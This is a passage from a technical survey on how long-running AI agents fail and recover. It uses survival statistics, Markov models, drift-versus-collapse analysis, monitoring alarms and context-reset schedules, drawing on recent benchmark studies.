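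An analyst can distinguish this pattern from ageing by comparing runs of different ages in the same state. If the failure rate of contaminated runs and the error rate of sound runs both stay constant as the runs get older, age has no effect of its own. The comparison requires the times of errors and recoveries as well as failures.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected such dates for 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

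| Model | Tasks | Errors | Share the agent fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Web only | 201 | 33% |

All four models are now well behind the best ones. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did worse on conversations with many tool calls. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the model later recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

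These shares correspond to r/(r + b), the probability that an error ends in recovery in the three-state model, not to r itself. If r were 0.5 and b were 0.05, agents would fix 91% of their errors. An agent that fixes half its errors has an r equal to its b.

Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer, but the slowest took 78. A constant chance of recovery at each step would not produce both figures. If that chance were 30%, the median would be two steps, but fewer than one recovery in a billion would take 78. Agents must therefore fix some errors almost at once and struggle with others, and an error that has already lasted ten steps is probably harder to fix than a new one. Duan and colleagues found that agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to correct it varied more.

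Some of the other 678 errors may have been repairable. An agent that makes a mistake three steps before the step limit has only three steps to fix it, so if the mistake remains when the run ends, the analyst should treat it as right-censored. If the agent instead declares the task finished with the mistake still in place, the error is terminal. Duan and colleagues count both kinds as unrecovered, so their 52% recovery rate may understate the share of errors that agents could fix with more time.

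Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to identify errors that an agent would never fix, based on the error and the few steps before it. It identified 59% to 75% of these errors, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. Duan and colleagues did not test whether intervening after a warning helped.

### Overdrafts in E-Commerce Bench

A run in E-Commerce Bench goes bankrupt after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so its account shows trouble before the run fails. Fan and colleagues report overdrafts in 17 of the 90 runs, on 177 mornings in all. Ten of these runs went bankrupt, so at least 100 of the 177 mornings belonged to their final streaks. One Claude Opus 4.6 run survived 15 scattered overdrafts.

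The total number of overdrafts is therefore a poor measure of danger, because 15 scattered overdrafts can do less harm than ten in a row. The three-state model also needs to change, since an overdrawn run can't fail on the first nine mornings of a streak. An analyst can split the contaminated state into one state for each morning of the streak. A new streak lasts ten mornings 0.2% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance of getting back above zero each day, and 39% of the time if that chance is 10%.

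On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the agent already had enough money in its wallet on the sales platform to clear the overdraft and only needed to transfer it to the bank. The harness warns agents about the ten-day rule when their balance is low, but no tool reports how many mornings have already counted toward it, so agents have to keep track themselves.

### What makes recovery possible

Serval changed the chance of recovery by adding reminders. In the ledger task, the experimenter raised Qwen3-8B's counter by ten at about step 100. In all 20 runs without a reminder, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, a short note before each later message gave the last correct value, and every run returned to the right count within two steps. Both conditions used the same model, so r depends on the information an agent receives as well as on the model.

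A single reminder was less dependable than one before every message. In a further experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message and gave the correct value once, right after the counter first went wrong. Of the 15 runs that made an error, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and four recovered but later went wrong again. Four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and one made its error too late to judge. When the reminder came before every message, none of 20 runs made an error. The program that sent the reminders had access to the correct value, which the operator of a real agent may not have.

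Agents often have evidence of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure showed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 34 runs, someone or something responded to the trouble, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but still relied on the same mistaken belief.

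That last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and traced the error that led to each failure. This excluded any error that an agent had fully repaired. The study is more useful for its estimates of which controls could have acted on the errors it traced.

| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
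| A description of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

A language model made these judgements from the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The model also judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

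*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's context and its environment to the same earlier point, then gives the agent information about what happened in previous attempts. The system achieved higher success rates than the methods it was compared with, but it works only in environments it can restore, so it can't undo actions such as sending an email to a supplier.

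### Fitting a Markov chain to agents' logs

Real logs contain more than three kinds of step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes a way to build a larger chain from these logs. A program groups similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, then counts how often one state follows another. Every run ends in one of two terminal states, success or failure.

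Let Q be the table of probabilities for moving between the states that are not terminal, and let I be the identity matrix. The fundamental matrix

N = (I − Q)^(−1)

gives the average number of steps a run spends in each state before it ends. For a sound run in the three-state model, the entries are (r + b)/(bq) and 1/b, the same two terms as before. With ten or twenty states no short formula exists, but a computer can still invert the matrix.

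The method depends on the Markov assumption, which Tran-Truong and Le test in two ways. The first test compares predicted and observed times of success. The second checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is known. They created 15 sets of artificial logs in which the previous state did matter. The first test detected this dependence in none of the sets and the second in all of them, so a good match on timing alone is weak evidence for the model.

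On seven other sets of artificial logs, the fitted chains predicted the share of runs that had succeeded by each step to within about five percentage points. But those logs came from true Markov chains, so the result shows only that the program can recover a chain where one exists. Real agents may not follow such a chain. The recovery times that Duan and colleagues measured suggest that the chance of leaving the contaminated state depends on how long the run has been in it. Separate states for new and old errors could represent this, but would add more probabilities to estimate.

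### Counting repeated failures

When an agent continues after each failure, the analyst can use measures for recurrent events. For example, an operator might repair each failure immediately in four runs of the same job.

| Run | Days on which it failed | Last day observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 7 | 30 |
| B | None | 30 |
| C | 12 | 20 |
| D | 5, 25 | 30 |

The mean cumulative function M(t) is the average number of failures per run by time t. It uses all six of these events, whereas a curve of first failures would use only three. At each failure time, the analyst divides the number of failures by the number of runs under observation and adds the result to a running total. The first five failures add 1/4 each. Run C has left observation by day 25, so the last failure adds 1/3, and M(30) is 1.58. The curve bends upwards if failures are becoming more frequent and flattens if they are becoming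 rarer.

Terminal failures complicate this measure. To estimate how many failures an operator will see, the analyst must keep counting runs after they fail terminally, with zero further failures for each. Removing these runs, as one removes censored runs, estimates how many failures there would be if no run ever ended. An agent whose runs fail terminally early can also have a low M(t), so the analyst should report M(t) with a survival curve for terminal failure.

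Run A failed after gaps of 4, 2 and 1 days but then worked for 23 days without a failure, so the shortening gaps were not the start of a lasting decline. Across all four runs, three first failures occurred over 51 days (0.059 per day), and three repeat failures occurred over the 59 days after a first failure (0.051 per day). These few runs therefore give no sign that one failure makes the next more likely. The last gap in each run ended without a failure, and leaving it out would make the rate of repeat failures look far too high. If repairs take time, the analyst must exclude the days when the agent is not working.

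### Whether one failure makes the next likelier

With more data, we can test whether errors make later errors more likely by comparing the risk of an error after an earlier error with the risk when there was none. Differences between tasks can make this comparison misleading. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step of an easy task and 9% at each step of a hard one, with equal numbers of both tasks and independent errors within each task. Across all runs, the chance of an error is 8.2% right after an error and 4.8% right after a correct step, because most errors come from hard tasks.

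The same doubt applies to a result that Wang and colleagues cite from an older coding agent. GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some files are harder to edit, and failures cluster in those files, which may explain the lower rate.

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes this problem. Lee (2026) did this for tool calls in *Capable but Unreliable*, counting a call as off-path if it was not among those that successful runs shared. After an off-path call, the probability that the next call was also off-path rose by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling. But runs can still differ by luck, and a single wrong turn may lead to ten off-path calls without any of them causing the next. Lee found no measurable difference between successful and failed runs during their first half, which is evidence against early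 luck but not against a later wrong turn.

Task difficulty also complicates measures of recovery, because a hard task can both cause errors and make them difficult to fix. Duan and colleagues report that, among the 727 runs with errors and a recorded outcome, agents completed 60% of the tasks when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed some and 21% when they fixed none. Fixing errors presumably helps, but easy tasks would produce a similar pattern because their errors are easier to fix. A run in which the agent fixed only some errors must also contain at least two, which suggests a harder task. The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between models. When the comparison was limited to tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Kimi K2.5's recovery rate fell from 61% to 53%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's hardly changed.

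Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After an agent had fixed one error, it fixed 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of other errors. But the first recovery shows that this type of error was fixable on that task, so the 76% rate would be high even if the agent had learned nothing. Runs with many errors also dominate the comparison, since a run with six recovered errors in a row supplies 15 pairs of errors.

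An analyst who has only logs can extend the step-by-step regression from the marshmallow study by recording in each row how many errors the run had already made and giving each task its own baseline risk. This accounts for differences between tasks but not for luck within a run. An experimenter can account for luck too by inserting an error into randomly chosen runs, much as in the tests of self-conditioning. Comparing how long runs with and without the inserted error take to recover from their next natural error would show whether the inserted error also made recovery harder.

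## Gradual decline and sudden collapse

An agent's work may get slightly worse each week until the operator no longer accepts it, or the agent may work normally until a single event ends the run. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which introduces a test of how agents' memories degrade, describes both patterns. A coding agent that compresses months of project history into a fixed-size summary loses rarely used details, such as which version of a library the project uses. Another agent may be reliable for weeks and then get worse after one rewrite of its memory.

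Gradual decline gives the operator a warning. It also lets an analyst forecast failures before any run has failed, by measuring how fast healthy runs are getting worse. If runs collapse without warning, the analyst can learn much less from healthy runs about when the next failure will come.

### Drift towards a floor

Suppose an operator scores an agent's work each day out of 100. The score starts at 90, and the operator replaces the agent when it reaches 60. Let d be the starting distance above this floor (30 points), μ the average loss per day, and σ the standard deviation of the daily change. A run that loses μ points a day uses up its d points after an average of

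mean time to failure = d/μ

By then, the random part of the daily changes has added a variance of σ² × d/μ to the score. Each point is worth 1/μ days, so dividing by μ² converts this variance from points to days:

variance of time to failure = dσ²/μ³

Both formulas are exact if the score changes continuously, in which case the failure times follow an inverse Gaussian distribution.

With d = 30, μ = 1 and σ = 5, the mean time to failure is 30 days and the standard deviation is √750, or about 27 days. Half the runs fail by day 21, but one in nine lasts at least 60 days. If σ were 1, the standard deviation would be 5.5 days and most runs would fail within a week of day 30. So steady decline makes the failure date predictable only if random variation is small.

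The hazard across all runs starts at zero, peaks at about 4.6% per day around day 17 and then falls slowly towards 2%. It falls because the runs that last longest are those whose random changes were mostly upward, not because agents stop declining. An operator who knows a run's score can make a better forecast, because a run with x points left has an average of x/μ days left, whatever its age. A 40-day-old run with a score of 85 is therefore safer than a five-day-old run with a score of 70.

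To estimate μ, the analyst divides the points lost by the days observed. After a combined 200 days of observation, the standard error is 5/√200, or 0.35 points per day. An estimate of 1 point per day then has a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.7, which puts the mean life between 18 and 98 days. This range is wide, but the analyst can calculate it without observing any failures.

### Sudden shocks

In the simplest shock model, disturbances such as late deliveries arrive at random at an average rate of ν per day. Each one ends the run with probability p, regardless of what came before. Fatal disturbances therefore arrive at a rate of νp per day, and

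S(t) = exp(−νpt)

This is the constant-hazard curve, with a mean life of 1/(νp). If disturbances arrive every three days on average and one in ten is fatal, the mean life is 30 days, the same as in the drift example, and the standard deviation is also 30 days.

| Day | Still working under drift | Still working under shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | 83% | 72% |
| 20 | 53% | 51% |
| 30 | 34% | 37% |
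| 60 | 11% | 14% |

From day 20 on, the two columns are within about three percentage points of each other, so failure times alone can distinguish the models only by differences in the first days, and only with many runs. Healthy runs also provide little information about the shock rate. By the rule of three, 200 days without a failure give a lower bound of about 67 days on the mean life, but no upper bound.

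Real agents may fall between the two models. If each shock lowers the score instead of ending the run, a 30-point loss looks like drift when it comes from many one-point shocks and like a collapse when it comes from a single shock.

Averaging scores across runs can make sudden collapse look like gradual decline. Suppose every run scores 90 until it collapses to zero, with the shock rate above. The average score is 64 on day 10, 46 on day 20 and 33 on day 30, which looks like steady decline even though every run scores either 90 or zero. Similarly, much of the fall in average tool use in Vending-Bench came from runs that had already ended. Analysts should therefore plot each run separately. Aligning the runs by failure date also helps, because it shows any decline in the last days before failure.

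### ReLiveGym

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on eight tasks that last between two weeks and two months of simulated time. The environment replays real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards, and shows the agent only what was public at each moment. The clock advances only when the agent waits, which it can do by calling a sleep tool, writing a program that watches for events, or relying on a schedule that wakes it at fixed times. The study covered eight fairly cheap models and ran each set-up three to six times.

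In one task, an agent must deliver a digest of ten popular Reddit posts each day for 30 days. In one run with the sleep tool, a Claude Haiku agent worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. A day without a digest scores zero, so a run with seven perfect days would score about 23%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 42% on this task with the sleep tool. That average could come from runs that get four posts in ten right every day, or from runs that are accurate until they stop. The runs differed clearly, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With a fixed schedule the average was 96%, which suggests that the agent could write the digests but was bad at deciding when to wake up.

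Jin and colleagues report scores for whole runs, not for each week, so the results can't show whether agents got worse on average. The only weekly figure is the median sleep interval in a task where agents try to recommend new Reddit posts that will become popular. Agents with the sleep tool usually chose an interval at the start and kept to it, and the median changed by less than an hour from week to week. Keeping to an interval could also be harmful, because a recommendation earns nothing six hours after the post appears. In one Qwen3.7-plus run, the agent woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs where the agent woke every six. That run had a bad plan from the first day, so it neither declined nor collapsed.

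Running out of money was closer to the drift model. Each run had a fixed budget for model calls and ended when it ran out. On the same Reddit task, Claude Haiku 4.5 runs on a fixed schedule covered an average of 23% of the 30 days, or about a week. An operator who tracked daily spending could have forecast the early end after a day or two.

### Sharp drops as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the task length at which agents break down. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining separate tasks. They collected over 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

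In HORIZON, success was stable or declined slowly as subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and later on operating systems and databases. Even a small extension made robot tasks much harder. HORIZON measures length in subtasks, and one extra database subtask may add two or three operations, so a drop that is steep per subtask can be milder per action. Like METR's data, these results compare tasks of different lengths, not stages of a single run. Mittal, however, found geometric decline rather than a sharp drop in most cases.

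In the letter-replacement and arithmetic tests by Hou and colleagues, which ruled out a constant risk per step, accuracy fell to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task. Four different formulas gave estimates of this point within 15% of each other. These lengths fill only a tiny part of a context window, so the models had not run out of space.

The drop that Hou and colleagues call an accuracy cliff is spread over many steps. Its width is the number of extra steps over which accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, divided by the number of steps at which accuracy is 50%. A constant risk of failure at each step gives a width of 2, and the measured widths were between 0.61 and 1.55. Even at the narrowest width, the accuracy of a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps would fall from 80% to 20% over about 61 steps.

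Splitting a task into parts also tests whether every step carries the same risk, because if it did, splitting would not reduce the chance of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of quantum operators correctly half the time at a length of about 80. Splitting the strings into two parts raised that length to 136, and splitting them into three raised it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often made mistakes when putting the parts back together.

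A sharp drop can also have a gradual cause. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier text to use) add up without affecting the answer until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r reflects the size of the small errors. The table sets r at 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant risk that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

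| Length | Hidden errors with a threshold | Constant risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

The full formula has a second parameter for the number of plausible wrong answers. It fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once the prompt required a particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model had been using different methods for problems of different lengths. If this account is right, something inside the model could drift for some time before an observer who sees only the answers notices a sudden failure. The evidence again comes from separate problems, not from days of continuous work.

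Pass-or-fail scoring can create a similar illusion, because an agent that completes nine tenths of a task counts the same as one that completes nothing. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave partial credit for subtasks in 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models. On the shortest tasks, 76% of runs passed and the average credit across all runs was 0.81, so the failed runs must have averaged about 0.21. On the longest tasks, 53% passed and the average credit was 0.59, so the failed runs averaged about 0.13. Most failures were therefore not near misses. Some of the low scores may come from the harness, which stopped runs that repeated the same call three times or used too many tokens.

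### Replaying single runs

The most direct evidence comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took runs in which an agent had failed to fix a software bug, rebuilt the exact state of the files after selected steps, and let the agent continue from each state, usually between 8 and 32 times. The share of continuations that succeed gives the agent's chance of success at that step. Plotting this chance against the steps shows where it fell in an individual run. Each curve took 331 continuations on average.

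Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise.

| Agent | Cliffs | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 40 |

Gradual decline was more common for both agents, though a third of the failures were sudden. In one sudden failure, an agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, although nothing visibly went wrong at that step.

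These proportions are rough. Each estimate rests on few continuations, and the cut-off of one half is a choice. The agent had a limit of 100 steps, so continuations that started later had fewer steps left in which to succeed, which can alone lower the curve. When Shen and colleagues gave the continuations from ten runs the full limit, two of the runs changed category. The study also used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and a rare failure on a task that an agent nearly always solves might look different.

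### Telling the two apart

An operator usually can't replay a live deployment hundreds of times, but can test each run's scores for a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as detecting a shift at an unknown time while balancing false alarms against delay. A standard method is CUSUM, which adds up shortfalls from the normal score. For an agent that normally scores 90, with x_t the score on day t, the operator could compute

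C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (90 − x_t) − 5)

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when C exceeds 20. Subtracting 5 each day keeps small dips from adding up.

If the score falls by exactly one point a day, the alarm comes on day 11, when the score is 79, 19 days before the score reaches 60. A threshold of 40 would give fewer false alarms but delay this alarm to day 14. If the score instead drops from 90 to zero overnight, the alarm comes the same day and gives no advance warning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM in this way to raise alarms during an agent's run, before the outcome is known.

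An alarm shows that something changed, but the analyst has to look back over the whole series to tell whether the change was gradual. One method splits the series into segments and chooses the breaks between them that give the best fit, with a penalty for each extra break. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies this method to models in training. A collapse produces one large break, while a steady decline can produce several small ones, so the analyst should also fit a sloping line and check whether it describes the run better.

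Whether a test detects collapse correctly depends on the score it uses. Khanal and colleagues flagged a "meltdown" when the variety in an agent's last five tool calls suddenly increased. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of runs, although they also completed the most long tasks. This measure would miss an agent stuck repeating one call, which has the lowest possible variety, and may flag an agent that tries several tools for good reason. Repetition may be a better sign of decline. A review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cites a study in which software agents reread files and repeated failed calls more often as conversations grew longer.

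The analyst can also check whether an early score predicts the time to failure, by taking all runs still working on day 10 and comparing how much longer they last at different scores, with unfinished runs treated as censored. In the drift example, a run that scores 70 on day 10 has an average of ten days left, and a run that scores 90 has thirty. Under the simple shock model, both have an average of thirty. A link between score and survival can also appear without drift, because a run with a bad supplier may score lower from the start and be more likely to collapse. The analyst should therefore check whether a falling score predicts failure among runs that started at the same level. With only a few failures, this analysis could miss a real link.

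In a related experiment, Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted each day's output only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. On the popular-posts task, this raised the average score in all six combinations of model and waking method, though several gains were small compared with the variation between runs. It did not consistently help on a task about predicting market moves. Early results can therefore identify an agent with a bad plan, but they would not have revealed the failure of the Claude Haiku agent that slept for three weeks, because it worked normally for its first seven days. An alarm after the first missed digest would have caught that failure within a day.

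## Restarting an agent or clearing its context

An operator who thinks a run is getting worse can reset it by starting a fresh context, with or without notes from the old one. Engineers have long done something similar with ordinary programs. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping a continuously running program and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. A server would restart when it was least busy, and a long calculation would restart from its last saved checkpoint. They describe using the method in an AT&T system that collected telephone billing data.

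Restarting helps long-running programs because some faults accumulate, such as memory that a program reserves but never releases. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves for one model that the failure rate rises as these leaks build up and settles at a constant level without leaks. The value of resetting an agent also depends on how its failure rate changes during a run.

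### When a reset helps

Suppose each reset makes the agent as good as new. The work then consists of separate cycles with the same survival function, which statisticians call a renewal process. To survive n cycles of length τ, the agent must survive each one, so its chance is

S(τ)^n = exp(−nH(τ))

Without resets, its chance of lasting equally long is exp(−H(nτ)). Resets therefore help if nH(τ) is smaller than H(nτ). Dividing both by nτ gives a comparison of two average hazards:

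H(τ)/τ < H(nτ)/(nτ)

The left side is the average hazard over one cycle, and the right side is the average over the whole period without resets. Resets help if the hazard rises throughout, because the first cycle is then safer than the rest. They make no difference if the hazard is constant, and they make failure more likely if it falls, because each reset returns the agent to the period when its hazard is highest.

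If failures follow a Weibull curve, resetting multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1−k). The table applies this to an agent that has a median life of 10 days and must run for 30.

| Resets | k = 1.5 (rising hazard) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 (falling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Every 10 days | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Every 5 days | 23% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Every day | 52% | 12.5% | 0.5% |

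The second row is the same for all three curves because the agent survives each ten-day cycle half the time, whatever the value of k.

### Choosing the interval

With a rising hazard, more frequent resets always improve survival in this model, but each one costs time and tokens. Let c_r be the cost of a reset and c_f the cost of a failure, after which the operator starts a new agent. A cycle ends in a planned reset with probability S(τ) and in a failure otherwise. Its average length is the area under the survival curve up to τ. The long-run cost per day is the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length:

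C(τ) = [c_r S(τ) + c_f (1 − S(τ))] / ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

If a reset costs $10 and a failure costs $100, the cheapest schedule for the agent with k = 1.5 is to reset about every five days, at $6.50 a day. Never resetting costs $8.68 a day, and resetting every day costs $12.06. With a constant hazard, resetting every five days would raise the daily cost from $6.93 to $8.60 without preventing any failures.

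*Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, extends the model of Huang and colleagues and reaches a similar result. Restarting after a finite, nonzero interval can be best only if the hazard rises. If the hazard is constant or falls, it is best to restart either immediately or never.

Restarting immediately can make sense in their model because the clock starts when the program enters a state in which it is likely to fail. A restart returns the program to a healthy state, which helps even if the hazard in the bad state is constant. An operator who detects a serious error in an agent's context may therefore have good reason to reset that context, even if the agent's age does not itself affect its risk of failure.

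### Chains of fresh agents

One argument based on Hamilton's Weibull fits is that a chain of fresh agents does worse than a single agent that keeps going. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a Weibull shape parameter κ of 0.7, it completes a 160-hour job 16% of the time. If the job is split into ten 16-hour parts, a fresh agent completes each part 69% of the time, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

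This calculation assumes that the hazard decreases during each run. The earlier example with hazards of 0.1 and 1 per hour shows what happens if it doesn't. Without restarts, all three rows below have the same pooled survival curve.

| Why the pooled hazard falls | Lasts 10 hours without restarts | Lasts 10 hours with hourly restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Every run becomes safer as it goes on | 18% | 1% |
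| Some tasks are sturdy and others fragile | 18% | 18% |
| Some runs start well and others badly | 18% | 1% |

The argument holds in the first row, where an agent might become safer by learning the job. It fails when frailty differs between tasks, because a restarted agent still has the same task and therefore the same risk. Applying S(τ)^n to the pooled curve would then wrongly predict 1% survival.

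If early luck explains the fall in the failure rate, a restart gives the run a new chance of a good or bad start. Hourly restarts then do harm, because most runs that have lasted several hours started well, and restarting gives up that advantage. But an operator who can recognise a bad start should restart those runs. If every run had a good start, 37% would last ten hours. However, clearing the context may not undo a bad start. For example, if the agent signed a contract with an expensive supplier, that contract still applies after the restart.

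Zhao's estimates for METR's strongest models suggest that the hazard, if anything, rises during a task, so the argument's premise is doubtful for those models. The argument also leaves out the value of checking each part. If the operator can check every 16-hour part and have a fresh agent redo the failures, the ten parts take about 230 hours of work on average. If failures show only at the end, repeating the whole 160-hour job until one attempt succeeds takes about 1,000 hours on average.

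### What survives a reset

Few resets make an agent as good as new. Dohi and colleagues say that in many cases a repair probably doesn't renew software, so one of their models adds a clean restart after each repair.

Reliability engineers describe partial renewal with a virtual age. In one version, a reset multiplies the current virtual age by a factor a between 0 and 1. A reset makes the system as good as new if a = 0 and has no effect if a = 1. If a = 0.5, an agent that resets daily starts its second day with a virtual age of half a day and its third with three quarters of a day, and this starting age approaches one day with further resets. The table shows the agent's chance of lasting 30 days with daily resets.

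| Share of age that remains | k = 1.5 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.5% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 3% | 26% |

The virtual age that remains after a restart raises the risk of failure if the hazard increases with age, as when old errors carry over, and lowers it if the hazard decreases with age, as when the agent keeps its knowledge of the job. A real handover can carry over both errors and knowledge, which a single virtual age can't represent.

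The three-state model of sound, contaminated and failed runs can show the effect of errors that survive a reset. With a 3% chance of contamination per step, a 5% chance of failure per step once contaminated and no recovery, 11% of runs last 100 steps. Resetting every ten steps raises this to 57% if each reset removes any contamination, but only to 35% if each reset has a 50% chance of removing it.

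The handover can also cause failures. If each handover has a 5% chance of ruining the run, the agent with k = 1.5 has a 12% chance of surviving 30 days with daily resets and a 20% chance with resets every three days.

#### Files and summaries

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent still completes a task after a summary replaces its history. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run of each. One of 12 models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had left. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

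These figures probably overstate the loss from summarising. An agent that has solved a task three times may still fail the fourth time, particularly if it has no spare actions. The compression was also severe, given that histories on the coding tasks averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens.

On those coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had no record of the earlier work:

| Progress when interrupted | Original files, no history | Current files, no history | Current files and a summary |
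|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The figures in the first column fall partly because agents interrupted later had fewer actions left to redo the work. The current files alone preserved much of the progress, and adding a summary did not help at the earliest interruption point. On web searches, where the findings existed only in the context, the success rate with a summary fell from 52.9% at the first point to 34.6% at the last.

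Some summaries left out findings, so agents repeated work until they ran out of actions. Others presented tentative evidence as settled, which led agents to stop too soon. Such errors can persist through many resets because, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out, the summary is the only record of the past available to the agent and to later summaries.

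#### Notes over many sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* tested agents' notes over 50 sessions. With GPT-6 Luna, a summary that the model rewrote as the history grew lost 56% of the facts that the test tracked. A searchable archive of the raw conversations lost none, but the agent gave outdated values for 54% of the facts that had changed. Notes that the model managed itself lost 9% of the facts and led to outdated values for 6% of those that had changed. With the older GPT-4o mini, self-managed notes lost 76% and led to outdated values for 50%. How well a reset works therefore depends on both the format of the notes and the model that writes them.

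Clearing an agent's context does not undo its mistakes in the outside world. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents did worse when their history omitted an error that was still in the environment. A handover should therefore record any known errors that remain unfixed, even though Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the context can lead to more wrong answers.

### What tests of resets have measured

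Most published comparisons use BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares several ways of continuing when an agent has filled 80% of its 128,000-token context window.

| Method | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| No context management | 51.4 |
| Summarise and continue | 60.2 |
| Delete all earlier tool calls and start again | 67.6 |

Over 20% of the test cases exceeded the window, so both methods also gave agents more steps to find an answer. The gain over the first row therefore doesn't show that a fresh context is safer than an old one. The full reset did about as well as running several independent attempts and choosing the shortest, but used far fewer steps.

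A full reset may work well here because it gives the agent another chance to choose a good plan. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that when the context overflowed, the agent had often chosen a poor search plan early. Deleting the history and starting again raised the agent's BrowseComp scores by about ten points in both English and Chinese. This resembles the case of early luck because the overflow is a sign of a bad start.

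In an example from *AgentSwing* (2026), an agent trying to identify a rapper had pursued several wrong names and had just found a useful clue. Summarizing the context preserved the leading wrong name, and a full reset sent the agent back to a broad search. Keeping only the most recent turns preserved the clue, and the agent found the answer. *GLM-5* (2026) combines full resets with keeping recent turns. It keeps only recent turns until the context exceeds 32,000 tokens, then deletes everything. This beat full resets alone at every budget tested and reached a score of 75.9.

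Resetting helps less on harder searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a full reset combined with a check of the final answer raised the agent's score by 14 points on BrowseComp but by less than 7 on the paper's own questions, of which the agent still solved only 17%.

Results on coding tasks are mixed. *CompactionRL* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, to test models that had trained without summaries. When the harness summarised the context during the run, one model's score fell from 52.5% to 48.2%, while another's rose from 58.3% to 62.5%. Mittal's finding that a shortened context steepened the decline also shows that removing text can do harm.

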